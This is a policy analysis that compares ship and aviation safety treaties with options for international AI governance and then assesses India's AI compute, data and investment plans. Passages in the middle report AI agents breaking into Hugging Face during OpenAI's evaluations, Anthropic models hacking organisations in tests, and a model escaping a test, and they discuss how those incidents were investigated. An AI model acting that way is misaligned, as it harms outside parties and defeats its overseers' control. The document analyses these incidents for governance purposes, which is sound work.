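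### SOLAS and the value of silence

The main treaty on ship safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, known as SOLAS. Governments agreed on the first version in 1914, two years after the *Titanic* sank, and on the current one in 1974. It covers matters such as ships' structure, fire protection, lifeboats and radio.

The 1974 version of SOLAS was partly an attempt to fix how governments amended the treaty. Amendments to early shipping conventions usually needed acceptance from two thirds of the member countries, so a government could hold one up by doing nothing. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version six times between 1966 and 1973, but IMO's *Conventions* notes that none received enough acceptances to come into force.

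In 1974 governments switched to a procedure called tacit acceptance. Most technical amendments now take effect on a set date unless, beforehand, objections come from more than a third of the member governments or from governments whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

Suppose 150 countries belong to the treaty and IMO's members adopt a new rule on lifejackets. Forty governments formally accept it, five object and 105 never reply. The rule would fail under the old procedure, which would require 100 acceptances, but it takes effect under tacit acceptance because 51 objections would be needed to stop it.

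A few countries cannot make rules just because the others fail to object. Before the waiting period starts, an amendment must win two thirds of the votes in IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, with at least a third of the treaty's members present. The tonnage test gives extra weight to countries with large fleets. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register a large share of the world's ships, so with a few others they could block a rule that most countries wanted.

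The UK government (2020) published one example, a set of amendments to the code on life-saving appliances such as lifeboats and lifejackets. IMO's members decided that the amendments would count as accepted on 1 July 2015 unless enough governments had objected by then, and would take effect on 1 January 2016. IMO estimates that amendments now generally come into force within 18 to 24 months.

A government can opt out of an amendment by objecting, even if the rest adopt it. It can also accept the amendment but delay applying it for up to a year. As in aviation, refusing has a drawback, because other countries do not have to honour its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers.

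SOLAS has something like the sandboxes that Modi suggested in Evian. A government can exempt a ship with novel features from certain rules if those rules would seriously impede research. Its own government and the countries it visits must still judge the ship safe enough for its work. The government must send the details and its reasons to IMO, which passes them on to the other members, who can then learn from the experiment.

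### A voyage from Mumbai to Rotterdam

The country that registers a ship, called its flag state, has the first duty to check it. The flag state puts the treaty into national law, has the ship surveyed, issues its certificates and sets the penalties for violations. It may let a private organisation do the surveys, but it must guarantee that they are thorough.

For a cargo ship under the Indian flag, these duties fall to India's Directorate General of Shipping. The safety rules it applies require navigation equipment to have type approval before it is installed, so the manufacturer must show that the design meets the required standard. The ship's voyage data recorder, the maritime version of an aircraft's black box, needs a test every year. So does its automatic identification system, which broadcasts the ship's identity and position to nearby ships. The annual test certificate stays on board,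 where a foreign inspector can ask for it.

The ship arrives in Rotterdam, and a Dutch inspector comes aboard. Inspectors normally accept valid certificates as proof that a ship meets the standards, but this inspector sees a lifeboat so rusty that the crew cannot lower it. The inspector now has "clear grounds" for believing that the ship's condition does not match its certificate, which is the legal test for a more detailed inspection. IMO's *Port State Control Procedures* sets out these steps for inspectors.

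If the inspector confirms the fault, SOLAS requires that the ship be kept from sailing until it can do so without danger to the people on board. The Netherlands does not need India's consent to detain the ship, and IMO takes no part in the decision.

Detention works mainly because delay is expensive. Suppose repairing the lifeboat in Mumbai would have cost $10,000, and a three-day delay in Rotterdam costs the owner $90,000 on top of the repair. An owner who skips the repair in Mumbai pays $100,000 if the inspector finds the fault and nothing otherwise, so skipping it saves money on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in ten. The owner also has to consider that another inspector may check the ship at the next port.

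IMO's procedures also cover ships registered in countries outside SOLAS, and inspectors are supposed to treat them no more favourably than other ships. Without this rule, owners would have a good reason to register their ships in those countries.

The Dutch inspector can act only while the ship is in a Dutch port. If the crew breaks a rule in international waters, India is responsible for imposing the penalty. If they break one in Dutch waters, the Netherlands can prosecute under its own law or send the details to India. As an exception, a 1969 convention lets countries act against a foreign ship after an accident on the high seas if there is a grave risk of oil pollution.

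IMO has no power to enforce its conventions, but it has a stronger role in crew training. Under amendments in force since February 1997, governments must send it information on how they train, examine and certify seafarers, and its Maritime Safety Committee judges whether each country meets the requirements. Since 2016 IMO has also run compulsory audits of its members, which, like ICAO's, examine governments rather than individual operators.

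### Why countries comply without a world police

Governments enforce international aviation and shipping rules through national law and by controlling foreign airlines' and ships' access to their airports and harbours. An Indian shipowner, for example, has to satisfy Dutch inspectors to trade in Rotterdam. India also has a reason to find defects such as a rusty lifeboat before foreign inspectors do. Port authorities keep records of the ships they detain, and those in Europe more often inspect ships registered in countries with poor records, so one careless Indian owner could bring more inspections for careful ones. Neither of Modi's statements identifies a comparable point at which a government could stop an unsafe AI system.

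This pressure has little effect on operators who don't need the access. SOLAS generally applies only to international voyages and exempts warships, fishing boats and cargo ships under 500 tons. The Chicago Convention does not cover military, customs or police aircraft, and in wartime it does not restrict what the countries affected may do. Some shipowners also avoid strict ports such as Rotterdam, where inspectors could detain their ships. Since 2022 many old tankers, some under false flags, have carried Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions to buyers whose ports will let them in.

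## Whether aviation and shipping rules are a model for AI

A Dutch inspector can detain an unsafe ship because it is in a Dutch harbour. AI models don't pass through harbours, but a government can close its market to a product. The EU has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. The Next Web quoted Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that a company risks a fine just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation of its model.

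Computer chips offer a second, physical checkpoint. Developers train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

An AI system can do harm in a country where nobody sells it, whereas an airliner has to fly to a country to hurt people there. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still evaluating them. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a check on products entering a market would not have caught that model.

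Oversight of computing power might have, because the agents ran in data centres, which a government can inspect. However, only the country that hosts a data centre can easily inspect it. That country is in a position like a flag state's. In June the American government showed how strong that position is when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Most other countries have only the weaker powers of a port state. Chip controls also become less effective as developers learn to get the same performance from fewer chips, and they cannot restrict a model that people have already downloaded.

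### What counts as safe

Aviation regulators can test many things against an agreed pass mark. The maker of a large airliner, for example, has to show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) takes aviation as one of its models for AI, but concedes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about airworthiness. It adds that an audit before release is "a moving target" because AI's abilities change so quickly.

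Rare failures make agreement harder. If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than one such request in 1,000. If users send it a million dangerous requests a year, it could still comply with almost 1,000 of them. This estimate holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones, and attackers look for requests that nobody has tested. An aircraft engineer can use physics to calculate the load on a wing and then build the wing to bear 50% more, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a large model will behave.

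According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), aviation certification specialists acknowledge that their frameworks do not work for AI systems. The paper proposes applying aviation's requirements to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, so that each document would have to state the conditions under which it is valid and the evidence behind it. This is feasible because a document does not change while an inspector reads it, but a model may not follow the rules even if the document is complete.

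Governments could also start with cruder measures. The first SOLAS treaty required enough lifeboat places for everyone on board, which any inspector could count. An AI inspector could check whether a developer keeps records of what its agents do, lets outsiders test its models and has rehearsed shutting them down. A developer could pass all three checks and still release a dangerous model.

### Accepting another country's certificate

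Part of the system needed for mutual recognition already exists. Most large economies have a national body that checks whether testing laboratories and certifiers are competent, and these bodies recognise each other's work through two networks, IAF and ILAC. If India's body has approved a laboratory in Delhi, a French buyer can rely on that laboratory's report. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls these networks the infrastructure for mutual recognition but argues that they "must be extended" to AI.

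*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses membership of these networks as one indicator of a country's capacity to cooperate on AI. This indicator is easy to meet, because a country's accreditation body can belong to a network without ever having dealt with an AI system.

Mutual recognition can also spread one regulator's mistakes. Regulators around the world relied heavily on American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators, who have fewer experts and weaker tests, would probably rely on developers even more.

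But those regulators also showed they could withdraw their trust. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the United States a day after that. European officials then did their own checks before letting it fly again. Countries could begin more cautiously with AI by sharing test results and letting each government decide how to act on them. American and British government institutes did something similar in 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model.

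### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of accident investigation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets the rules for investigating plane crashes. Besides the country where the crash happened, the countries where the plane was registered, designed and built may take part, as may the country where its operator is based. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not assign blame.

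No such rules applied to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated it and agreed to let in three outside researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, and their findings appeared on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The aviation column below draws mainly on *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation.

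| | After a plane crash | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | An authority independent of the aviation regulator | OpenAI, and three outsiders by agreement with it |
| Scope | Causes, contributing factors and safety recommendations | For the outsiders, seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI chose |
| Evidence | The state must protect it for the investigators | About 1,300 records of agents' work, and talks with nine researchers; no access to the main model |
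| Publication | A public final report, within 12 months if possible | A public report after about six weeks, from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |

OpenAI was fairly cooperative. It invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data, and METR reported that OpenAI had made no important cuts to the report beyond those it mentions. But all this depended on OpenAI's consent. METR admitted that its work relies on good relations with AI companies. It also said that the fear of discouraging future invitations, which an investigator with a legal right of entry would not need, had influenced some decisions about the report.

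The agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. A crash investigator with similar limits could describe a flight's last hour in detail but could not ask who had serviced the engine.

AI investigators could have an advantage over aviation investigators because they can put the same model back into the same situation many times, changing one detail at a time. The nonprofit had asked for this kind of access, along with complete records, staff interviews and searches of the training data, according to The Decoder. But OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident and closed it even to its own researchers. The outside investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, mostly running on another OpenAI model that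 had played a small part in the attack.

Evidence from AI systems can disappear quickly as well. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) advises investigators to collect first whatever will vanish soonest, even if other evidence would prove more. It also notes that a regulator starts with only the reported outputs and whatever the company hands over.

Countries do not always meet aviation's standard for investigating crashes. In March 2026 ICAO acknowledged that some had stopped investigations or never published a report. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, a disproportionate share of the missing reports involve suspected attacks, intelligence or defence. Governments would probably raise the same security concerns about an AI system that hacks, so secrecy could be a bigger problem for AI than for aviation. In new guidance, ICAO suggests that a country with a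 conflict of interest hand its investigation to another country or invite observers. That would also suit a government investigating its country's most valuable AI company.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission has some of the legal powers that the outside researchers lacked. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, the first of which is to demand documents. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

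EU officials said that OpenAI had told them about the break-in before the public knew, and that Anthropic, whose models had hacked three organisations during tests, had done the same, Euronext reported. In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks became public in October. The Commission's AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relayed a Euronews report.

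*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

The AI Act may not apply to the lab incidents, because it exempts research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

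Even a successful case would differ from a crash investigation, because the Commission would be trying to establish whether the companies broke the Act, a narrower question than why their agents behaved as they did. It can fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales, so they have good reason to tell it no more than the law requires. Aviation avoids much of this problem by having separate bodies investigate crashes and enforce the rules. The Commission also has too few staff for either job. Its enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web, and Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38.

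### Does everyone want AI to be safe?

The rules for aviation and shipping had an advantage from the start, because the people who run planes and ships suffer when safety fails. Pilots are on board, and a crash can frighten passengers away from every airline.

Much of the harm from an AI system can fall on others rather than its developer, as Hugging Face found in July. Governments also have a motive to take risks with AI that they lack in aviation. No country gains a military advantage from unsafe airliners, but one that skips safety tests might get a powerful AI model months before its rivals. Fear of a competitor could therefore lead a government to accept risks it would otherwise reject. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports that scholars have contrasted the lack of agreement about AI's dangers with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima.

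Rivals can still agree on narrow rules. Neither the United States nor China wants a terrorist group to use AI to design a virus, or an uncontrolled AI agent in its power grid. An international system can also start without every rival. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, and international aviation grew without it. But a country outside an AI agreement could endanger everyone, whereas the danger from staying out of ICAO fell mostly on a country's own passengers.

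### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most developed version of Modi's comparison predates his interview by more than two years. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than inspect companies or models. It would check whether each country's rules and enforcement met a common standard, and its members would restrict trade with countries that failed.

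*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had made a similar suggestion a month earlier. Both works borrow from ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses countries' laws against money laundering. FATF may be the best precedent for AI, because money, like software, crosses borders without passing through a port. When FATF puts a country on its "grey list" for closer monitoring, foreign banks tend to treat its payments with more suspicion. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and tightened its laws to get off it.

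Arvania is an imaginary country whose companies make hospital scanners that use AI to look for tumours. In this example of how the proposal would work, twenty other countries, including India and France, have founded the new organisation.

1. **Standards.** The members agree that every country needs a regulator that can inspect AI developers and order tests.
2. **Review.** Arvania applies for a certificate. The reviewers find that it has a good law but that its regulator has never inspected anyone, so they turn it down.
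3. **Import ban.** The members stop buying Arvanian scanners. The ban extends to supply chains, so an Indian company that installs Arvanian software in its ambulances can no longer sell them to France.
4. **Chip ban.** If the members have also adopted export controls, they stop selling Arvania advanced AI chips.
5. **Response.** Arvania's companies were making $140 million a year from sales to members, and a proper regulator would cost $50 million. Arvania hires inspectors and applies again.

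Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start the plan without universal agreement, and that their trade rules would draw in others. The organisation would have to assess fewer than 200 governments instead of many thousands of companies.

A careful Arvanian company would lose its customers because of its government's failures, as Indian airlines lost the chance to add American routes in 2014. Enforcement would also be difficult. Customs officers cannot tell by looking at a scanner whose model is inside it, and they would not see Arvanian software that a hospital uses over the internet. The members would have to require records from suppliers and act against online services too.

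The proposal's incentives would put less pressure on a determined AI power, where they matter most, than on countries that mainly export ordinary products. If Arvania made its own chips and had a frontier model that its generals considered decisive, it would not give up the model for $140 million a year.

India's guidelines are voluntary, so if the organisation required enforceable rules for frontier developers, India might fail its first review and lose the foreign chips its AI plans depend on. Losing them would also conflict with Modi's demand for wide access to AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* offers a partial answer by suggesting that countries get help meeting the standards before facing restrictions on what they can buy.

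### Later criticism and alternatives

Scholars have since questioned whether older institutions can serve as templates. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises ICAO and the IMO for combining common standards with audits and accident investigation, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". *Beyond Training* (2026), which covers the governance of models already in use, compared four proposed types of international AI institution with three older systems, including aviation. It found no close match and treats the design question as open.

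One alternative is a "regime complex", in which several organisations with overlapping tasks each handle part of the problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes this as a possible outcome, along with hybrids that combine functions of ICAO, the nuclear inspectors of the IAEA and the UN's climate science panel. Separate bodies could start sooner, since a dispute over chip exports would not hold up an agreement on incident reports. But companies and governments could choose whichever body had the least demanding rules.

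*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty on the most powerful AI systems. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would be audited, and a network of government safety institutes could pause their work if the risks were unacceptable. Such a treaty would deal more directly with frontier models than an import ban on scanners would, but it needs the consent of the governments with the most to lose from a pause.

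### Slow standards and fast models

ICAO adopted its latest changes to Annex 13 on 27 March 2026, after several years of technical work, and they will not apply until 23 November 2028. Developers of open-weight models need about three months to catch up with the best closed models. An AI standard that named particular tests or abilities could be several generations out of date before anyone had to follow it.

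Part of the answer is to have different bodies handle the rules that change slowly and those that change quickly. A treaty could contain duties that will rarely need updating, such as testing a model before release, keeping records and reporting serious incidents. Technical bodies could then update the tests every few months, and national regulators could handle emergencies, as they did when they grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash. Governments would have to trust the technical bodies with a lot of power, since whoever writes the tests largely decides which models pass.

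### Armies and a handful of developers

The Chicago Convention leaves out military aircraft, and Trager and his co-authors leave out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that this gap is also common in national rules, and cites the EU AI Act's exemption for purely military systems. The study does not count defence rules because governments often keep them secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

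This exemption does less damage in aviation, because a fighter jet and an airliner are different machines. But an army can attack networks with the same AI model that a bank uses to protect its own. A government could therefore resist civilian inspections by pointing out that its army also uses the model. Inspectors could still examine the versions that companies sell to the public, which would protect most users but miss some of the most dangerous uses.

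Agreement on AI rules is easier in one way because so few companies build frontier models. Rules that bound perhaps a dozen of them would cover most of the leading models. Aviation is also concentrated, with Boeing and Airbus making most of the world's large airliners. But every country controls its own airspace, while most frontier AI companies answer to Washington or Beijing. Without those two governments, other countries can bargain only with access to their markets. The EU is one of the largest markets, but it had to ask for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model, The Next Web reported. Donald Trump also threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law. India could expect similar pressure if it closed its market to an American model.

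### What transfers most readily

Incident reporting and investigation would be the easiest parts to copy. They don't require governments to agree on how safe a model should be or to control what crosses a border, and a single country can start. *Beyond Training* finds the aviation comparison most useful here. It cites a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis that the EU separate incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators. Courts could still compensate victims, but companies would have less reason to hide mistakes from investigators trying to prevent future ones.

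India could include such a duty in the AI law it is considering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators need most: the agent's activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. A law could require companies to keep this material for a fixed period and hand it over after a serious incident. India could enforce that against companies with offices or many customers in the country, but it would need American help to investigate a test in a Californian laboratory.

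Sharing test results comes next, because governments can do it and still make their own decisions. Mutual recognition of certificates will have to wait until tests predict a model's behavior more reliably. The hardest part to reproduce will be the power to refuse entry to ships and aircraft, which gives ICAO and IMO standards most of their force.

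## "Design and develop in India, deliver to the world"

At the end of his inaugural address, Modi invited companies to build their AI models in India: "Design and Develop in India. Deliver to the World. Deliver to Humanity." The last sentence connects the offer to the summit's motto of welfare for all. If companies accepted, more leading AI developers would be within reach of Indian inspectors.

Modi justified the invitation by saying that India has "diversity, demography, and democracy", and that any model that succeeds there can be deployed globally, according to PMIndia's English text. He also mentioned secure data centres, a strong IT industry and a lively start-up scene.

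### Does success in India carry over?

A phone service that works in a dozen Indian languages has to cope with cheap handsets, noisy roads and callers who switch into English mid-sentence. Its developers will have learned to build speech systems from few recordings, which should help them in Nigeria or Indonesia, but the model would still need new recordings to learn Hausa or Javanese. Success in India also doesn't necessarily show that a model handles many languages, because one that handled only Hindi and English could win hundreds of millions of users.

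An AI service that covers its expenses when low-income Indians pay a few rupees a month should be affordable in other poor countries. But if it is cheap only because the Indian government pays for the computing, it will not have that subsidy in Kenya. A German bank may care more about a model's abilities and legal compliance than its price.

Medical software that works well in one country may work less well in another. Modi told ANI that AI was already helping local health centres detect tuberculosis. Suppose a program catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. At Indian clinics where 500 of 10,000 patients have the disease, it flags 450 of them and 475 healthy people, so about half its warnings are right. In a country where only 10 of 10,000 patients have it, the same program flags 9 of them and about 500 healthy people. Fewer than 2% of its warnings are right, and doctors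 would spend most of their follow-up time on people who are well.

India's large population is an advantage because it gives developers many users to learn from. Democracy has no obvious technical effect, though it may make some foreign buyers more comfortable. Success in India is decent evidence that a product is cheap and copes with variety, but it still has to be tested in each new country, so Modi's "any" is too strong. Products can also spread around the world without a diverse home market, as American chatbots did from a mostly English-speaking one.

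### From Make in India to the top three

The slogan extends Make in India, the campaign Modi launched in 2014 to attract factories and raise manufacturing to a quarter of the economy. Manufacturing has stayed far below that share, but electronics has done well. Vaishnaw said in July that mobile phones had become India's largest single export product (Times of Oman, *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, 2026). Many of these phones are foreign designs that Indian workers assemble, largely from imported parts. With "design and develop", Modi was asking for the more valuable work.

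His aim to make India one of the top three AI powers likewise depends on creating AI as well as using it. In PMIndia's interview transcript, he predicted that Indian models would serve billions of people in their own languages and that Indian AI start-ups would be worth "hundreds of billions". Sarvam, the best-known Indian model developer, was worth $1.5 billion in April. If Modi meant dollars, Sarvam's value would have to grow about 67-fold to reach even $100 billion.

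Modi also cited a Stanford University index, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which ranked India third in 2025. It combines dozens of indicators into one score for each country, including measures of research, investment, talent, infrastructure, policy and public opinion. Many of these indicators are national totals, which favour populous countries. The United States scored about 79 out of 100, China 37 and India 22, with South Korea and Britain not far behind India.

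By this measure India was already in the top three when Modi set the goal, so he must have had something more demanding in mind. The index measures how much AI activity a country has, not whether its companies can build a frontier model. PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026) omits that distinction and says Stanford ranked India among the world's top three AI nations.

### How the shared GPUs work

The government's main offer to developers is cheap access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in training and running AI models. At the Leaders' Plenary, Modi said India had 38,000 GPUs available and would add 24,000 more within six months (PMIndia).

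Companies, not the government, own most of these chips. They bid to supply each type at an hourly price, buy the chips and run them in their own data centres. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies then apply for time through an official website, and the government pays part of the bill. The usual subsidy is 40%, but developers of foundation models, large general models that others build on, can get all their computing for free, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

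PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) put the average subsidised price at 65 rupees per GPU per hour, "nearly one third of the global average cost". Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* quoted Vaishnaw's estimate that the market rate was $2.50 to $3, or about 259 rupees.

Renting 1,000 GPUs for 30 days takes 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 GPU-hours. The table shows what this would cost at different rates. The rate for Nvidia's H100, a powerful training chip, is 40% below the winning bid of about 140 rupees that Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported.

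| Rate | Rupees per GPU-hour | Cost of 720,000 hours (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Average subsidised price | 65 | 46.8 million |
| H100, after a 40% subsidy | 84 | 60.5 million |
| Average winning bid, before subsidy | 115.85 | 83.4 million |
| Market rate quoted by Vaishnaw | 259 | 186.5 million |

A start-up would pay about a quarter of the market price at the average rate, or about a third for H100s. The rupee figure for the market matches the top of Vaishnaw's range. At the bottom of that range, the market bill would be about 155 million rupees. Most of the saving comes from the low bids, and less from the subsidy.

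But the start-up might struggle to get 1,000 GPUs for a month. Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, said in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) that leases last at most seven days. A 30-day job would therefore need five leases in a row, and a delay between any two could interrupt it.

### Did the promised chips arrive?

Modi's deadline for the extra 24,000 GPUs was 19 August. Two days before he set it, Vaishnaw had promised 20,000 "in the coming weeks", so their numbers and timing differed.

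The official GPU count barely changed afterwards. It was 38,231 on 25 March, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026), and Singh reported more than 38,000 on 30 June. A day earlier, Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) had given 45,000 in its headline, but Organiser is a partisan weekly and the official figures don't support its number. In July, Vaishnaw assured industry leaders that the government would expand capacity. On 12 October, nearly eight weeks after the deadline, an official told Business Standard about a bidding round for 10,000 new GPUs. The government almost certainly missed Modi's target.

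Even the figure of 38,000 GPUs may overstate what developers could use at first. Officials count GPUs that have been "onboarded", but Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reported that suppliers had installed only about 17,300 by June 2025, when the government had approved 34,333.

But a shortage of chips may not be the main problem. The same October article quoted a senior official who said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported in August that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. The full pool could supply that in about ten days. The total may leave out chips the government reserved for foundation models, but it still suggests that many GPUs were idle.

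Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that supply and demand don't match partly because many of the GPUs are better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to training a frontier one. He also wanted guarantees of reliable service and multi-year commitments. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY suggested concentrating the chips on a few strong teams. If the government divided the pool equally among the 237 projects, each would get about 160 GPUs, far too few for a frontier model.

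The ministry responded by offering to buy five years of GPU time in the new round, which would protect suppliers from weak demand. It also planned to let them sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. This would keep the companies in business, but India would be exporting computing time instead of AI models.

### AIKosh and the 2026–27 budget

AIKosh is the government's online store of datasets and models. In February it held 7,541 datasets and 273 models from 20 sectors, according to PIB. By the previous December it had 11,000 registered users, who had downloaded 26,000 files. That is only about three downloads per item, although the quality of the datasets could matter more than their number.

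Subbarao thinks more of the IndiaAI Mission's budget should go to data. He noted that nearly half goes to computing and only a small part to datasets. He said even "50,000 H100s will not save you" if there is too little text in Indian languages. Vaishnaw has since welcomed a proposal for data trusts, in which universities would hold datasets for particular industries and set rules for their use. He suggested a pilot at IIT Hyderabad.

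Modi told ANI that the 2026–27 budget expanded support for data centres, but he didn't describe the measures. The main one is a tax holiday until 2047. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, offered it to foreign cloud companies that serve the world from Indian data centres. They must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller. Without the holiday, a foreign company might worry that using servers in India would let the Indian government tax part of its global profit.

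Sitharaman also simplified taxes for data centres that belong to the same group as the foreign company. The tax office will accept a declared profit of 15% on costs without dispute, so a centre that spends 1 billion rupees running the service can declare a profit of 150 million. These measures reward companies for putting servers in India, even if the servers only run models designed in California.

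The budget also set aside 10 billion rupees for a second phase of India's semiconductor programme, with an emphasis on research and training centres.

PIB expected data-centre capacity to grow from about 1,280 megawatts to four or five times that by 2030. The new centres would need roughly half as much power as India's nuclear plants can now produce. Rajesh Chhabra, a manager at the software company Acronis, warned in Singh's article that electricity could become as serious a constraint as GPUs.

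### The Indian models

Modi told the summit that three Indian companies had launched models and apps there. *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* (Madgula, 2026) names Sarvam, Gnani.ai and BharatGen as the developers of the new models. Sarvam presented two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay, presented Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model for Indian languages. Gnani.ai works mainly on speech.

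In its note on the summit, PIB said many Indian models were "rated better across multiple parameters" than leading international systems. It named no tests, rivals or scores, so nobody can check the claim from the note, and there is little independent evidence. A convincing comparison would come from testers with no stake in the result and include open-weight models from other countries, because an Indian start-up would probably use one of those if it didn't use an Indian model.

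In November Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs several companies' models on computers in India. Its customers were already using more than 450 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). That is about 320 tokens a day for every person in India, though a few large customers could account for most of it. The article gives no comparable figure for Sarvam's own models. DeepSeek's usage shows that a leading Indian developer found a large market for another company's model. Customers may prefer DeepSeek for its price or its coding ability, so Sarvam's models aren't necessarily worse at, say, Tamil.

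Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, described Sarvam's strategy as making local adaptation and deployment part of the product. That seems more promising than competing with much richer companies on general ability, but the product may be harder to export because adapting it to India adds less value elsewhere.

By August the Indian government had chosen to support 20 proposals for AI models: 12 for large models that handle several types of data and eight for small language models. The applicants will keep the intellectual property. Later that month the vice president, C. P. Radhakrishnan, launched Evon 3.3, a language model from Gnani.ai (webindia123's *AI to open new avenues of opportunities* (2026)).

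### Pledges, orders and money spent

Vaishnaw said during the summit that he expected more than $200 billion of investment in Indian AI within two years. PIB had already listed Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam and an $8.3 billion Amazon data centre in Maharashtra. The largest announcements that week came from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance, which promised about $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, which promised $100 billion by 2035. If both spread their spending evenly, they would together invest just over $50 billion in the two years Vaishnaw was describing.

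Equipment orders are better evidence than pledges. AM Intelligence placed a binding order for about 9,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems for a data centre in Hyderabad, with delivery in early 2027 (Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin*). The company's wider plan, at more than $8 billion, also covers the United States, Finland and Malaysia, so India will get only part of the money. In August, Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reported that the data-centre company Yotta would buy 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in all. If they arrive, Yotta alone will have two and a half times as many GPUs as the government's shared pool.

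The amounts actually spent are much smaller. When the shared pool had about 34,000 GPUs, the IndiaAI Mission had paid out roughly 1.12 billion rupees in GPU subsidies (Outlook Business), about 1% of its five-year budget. Business Standard's *India no longer catching up but creating new technologies* (2026) reports that a government research fund of 1 trillion rupees, which covers many technologies besides AI, had committed about 120 billion by late October. Private investors had matched that sum. These figures are all far below Vaishnaw's $200 billion, but his two years run until early 2028 and large data centres take time to build.

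### Training ten million people

In his Independence Day speech on 15 August, Modi said the government would work to give AI skills training to one crore (ten million) young people within a year, by August 2027. The figures in The Pioneer's *Modi unveils AI skilling push for one crore youth* (2026) work out to about 27,000 people a day.

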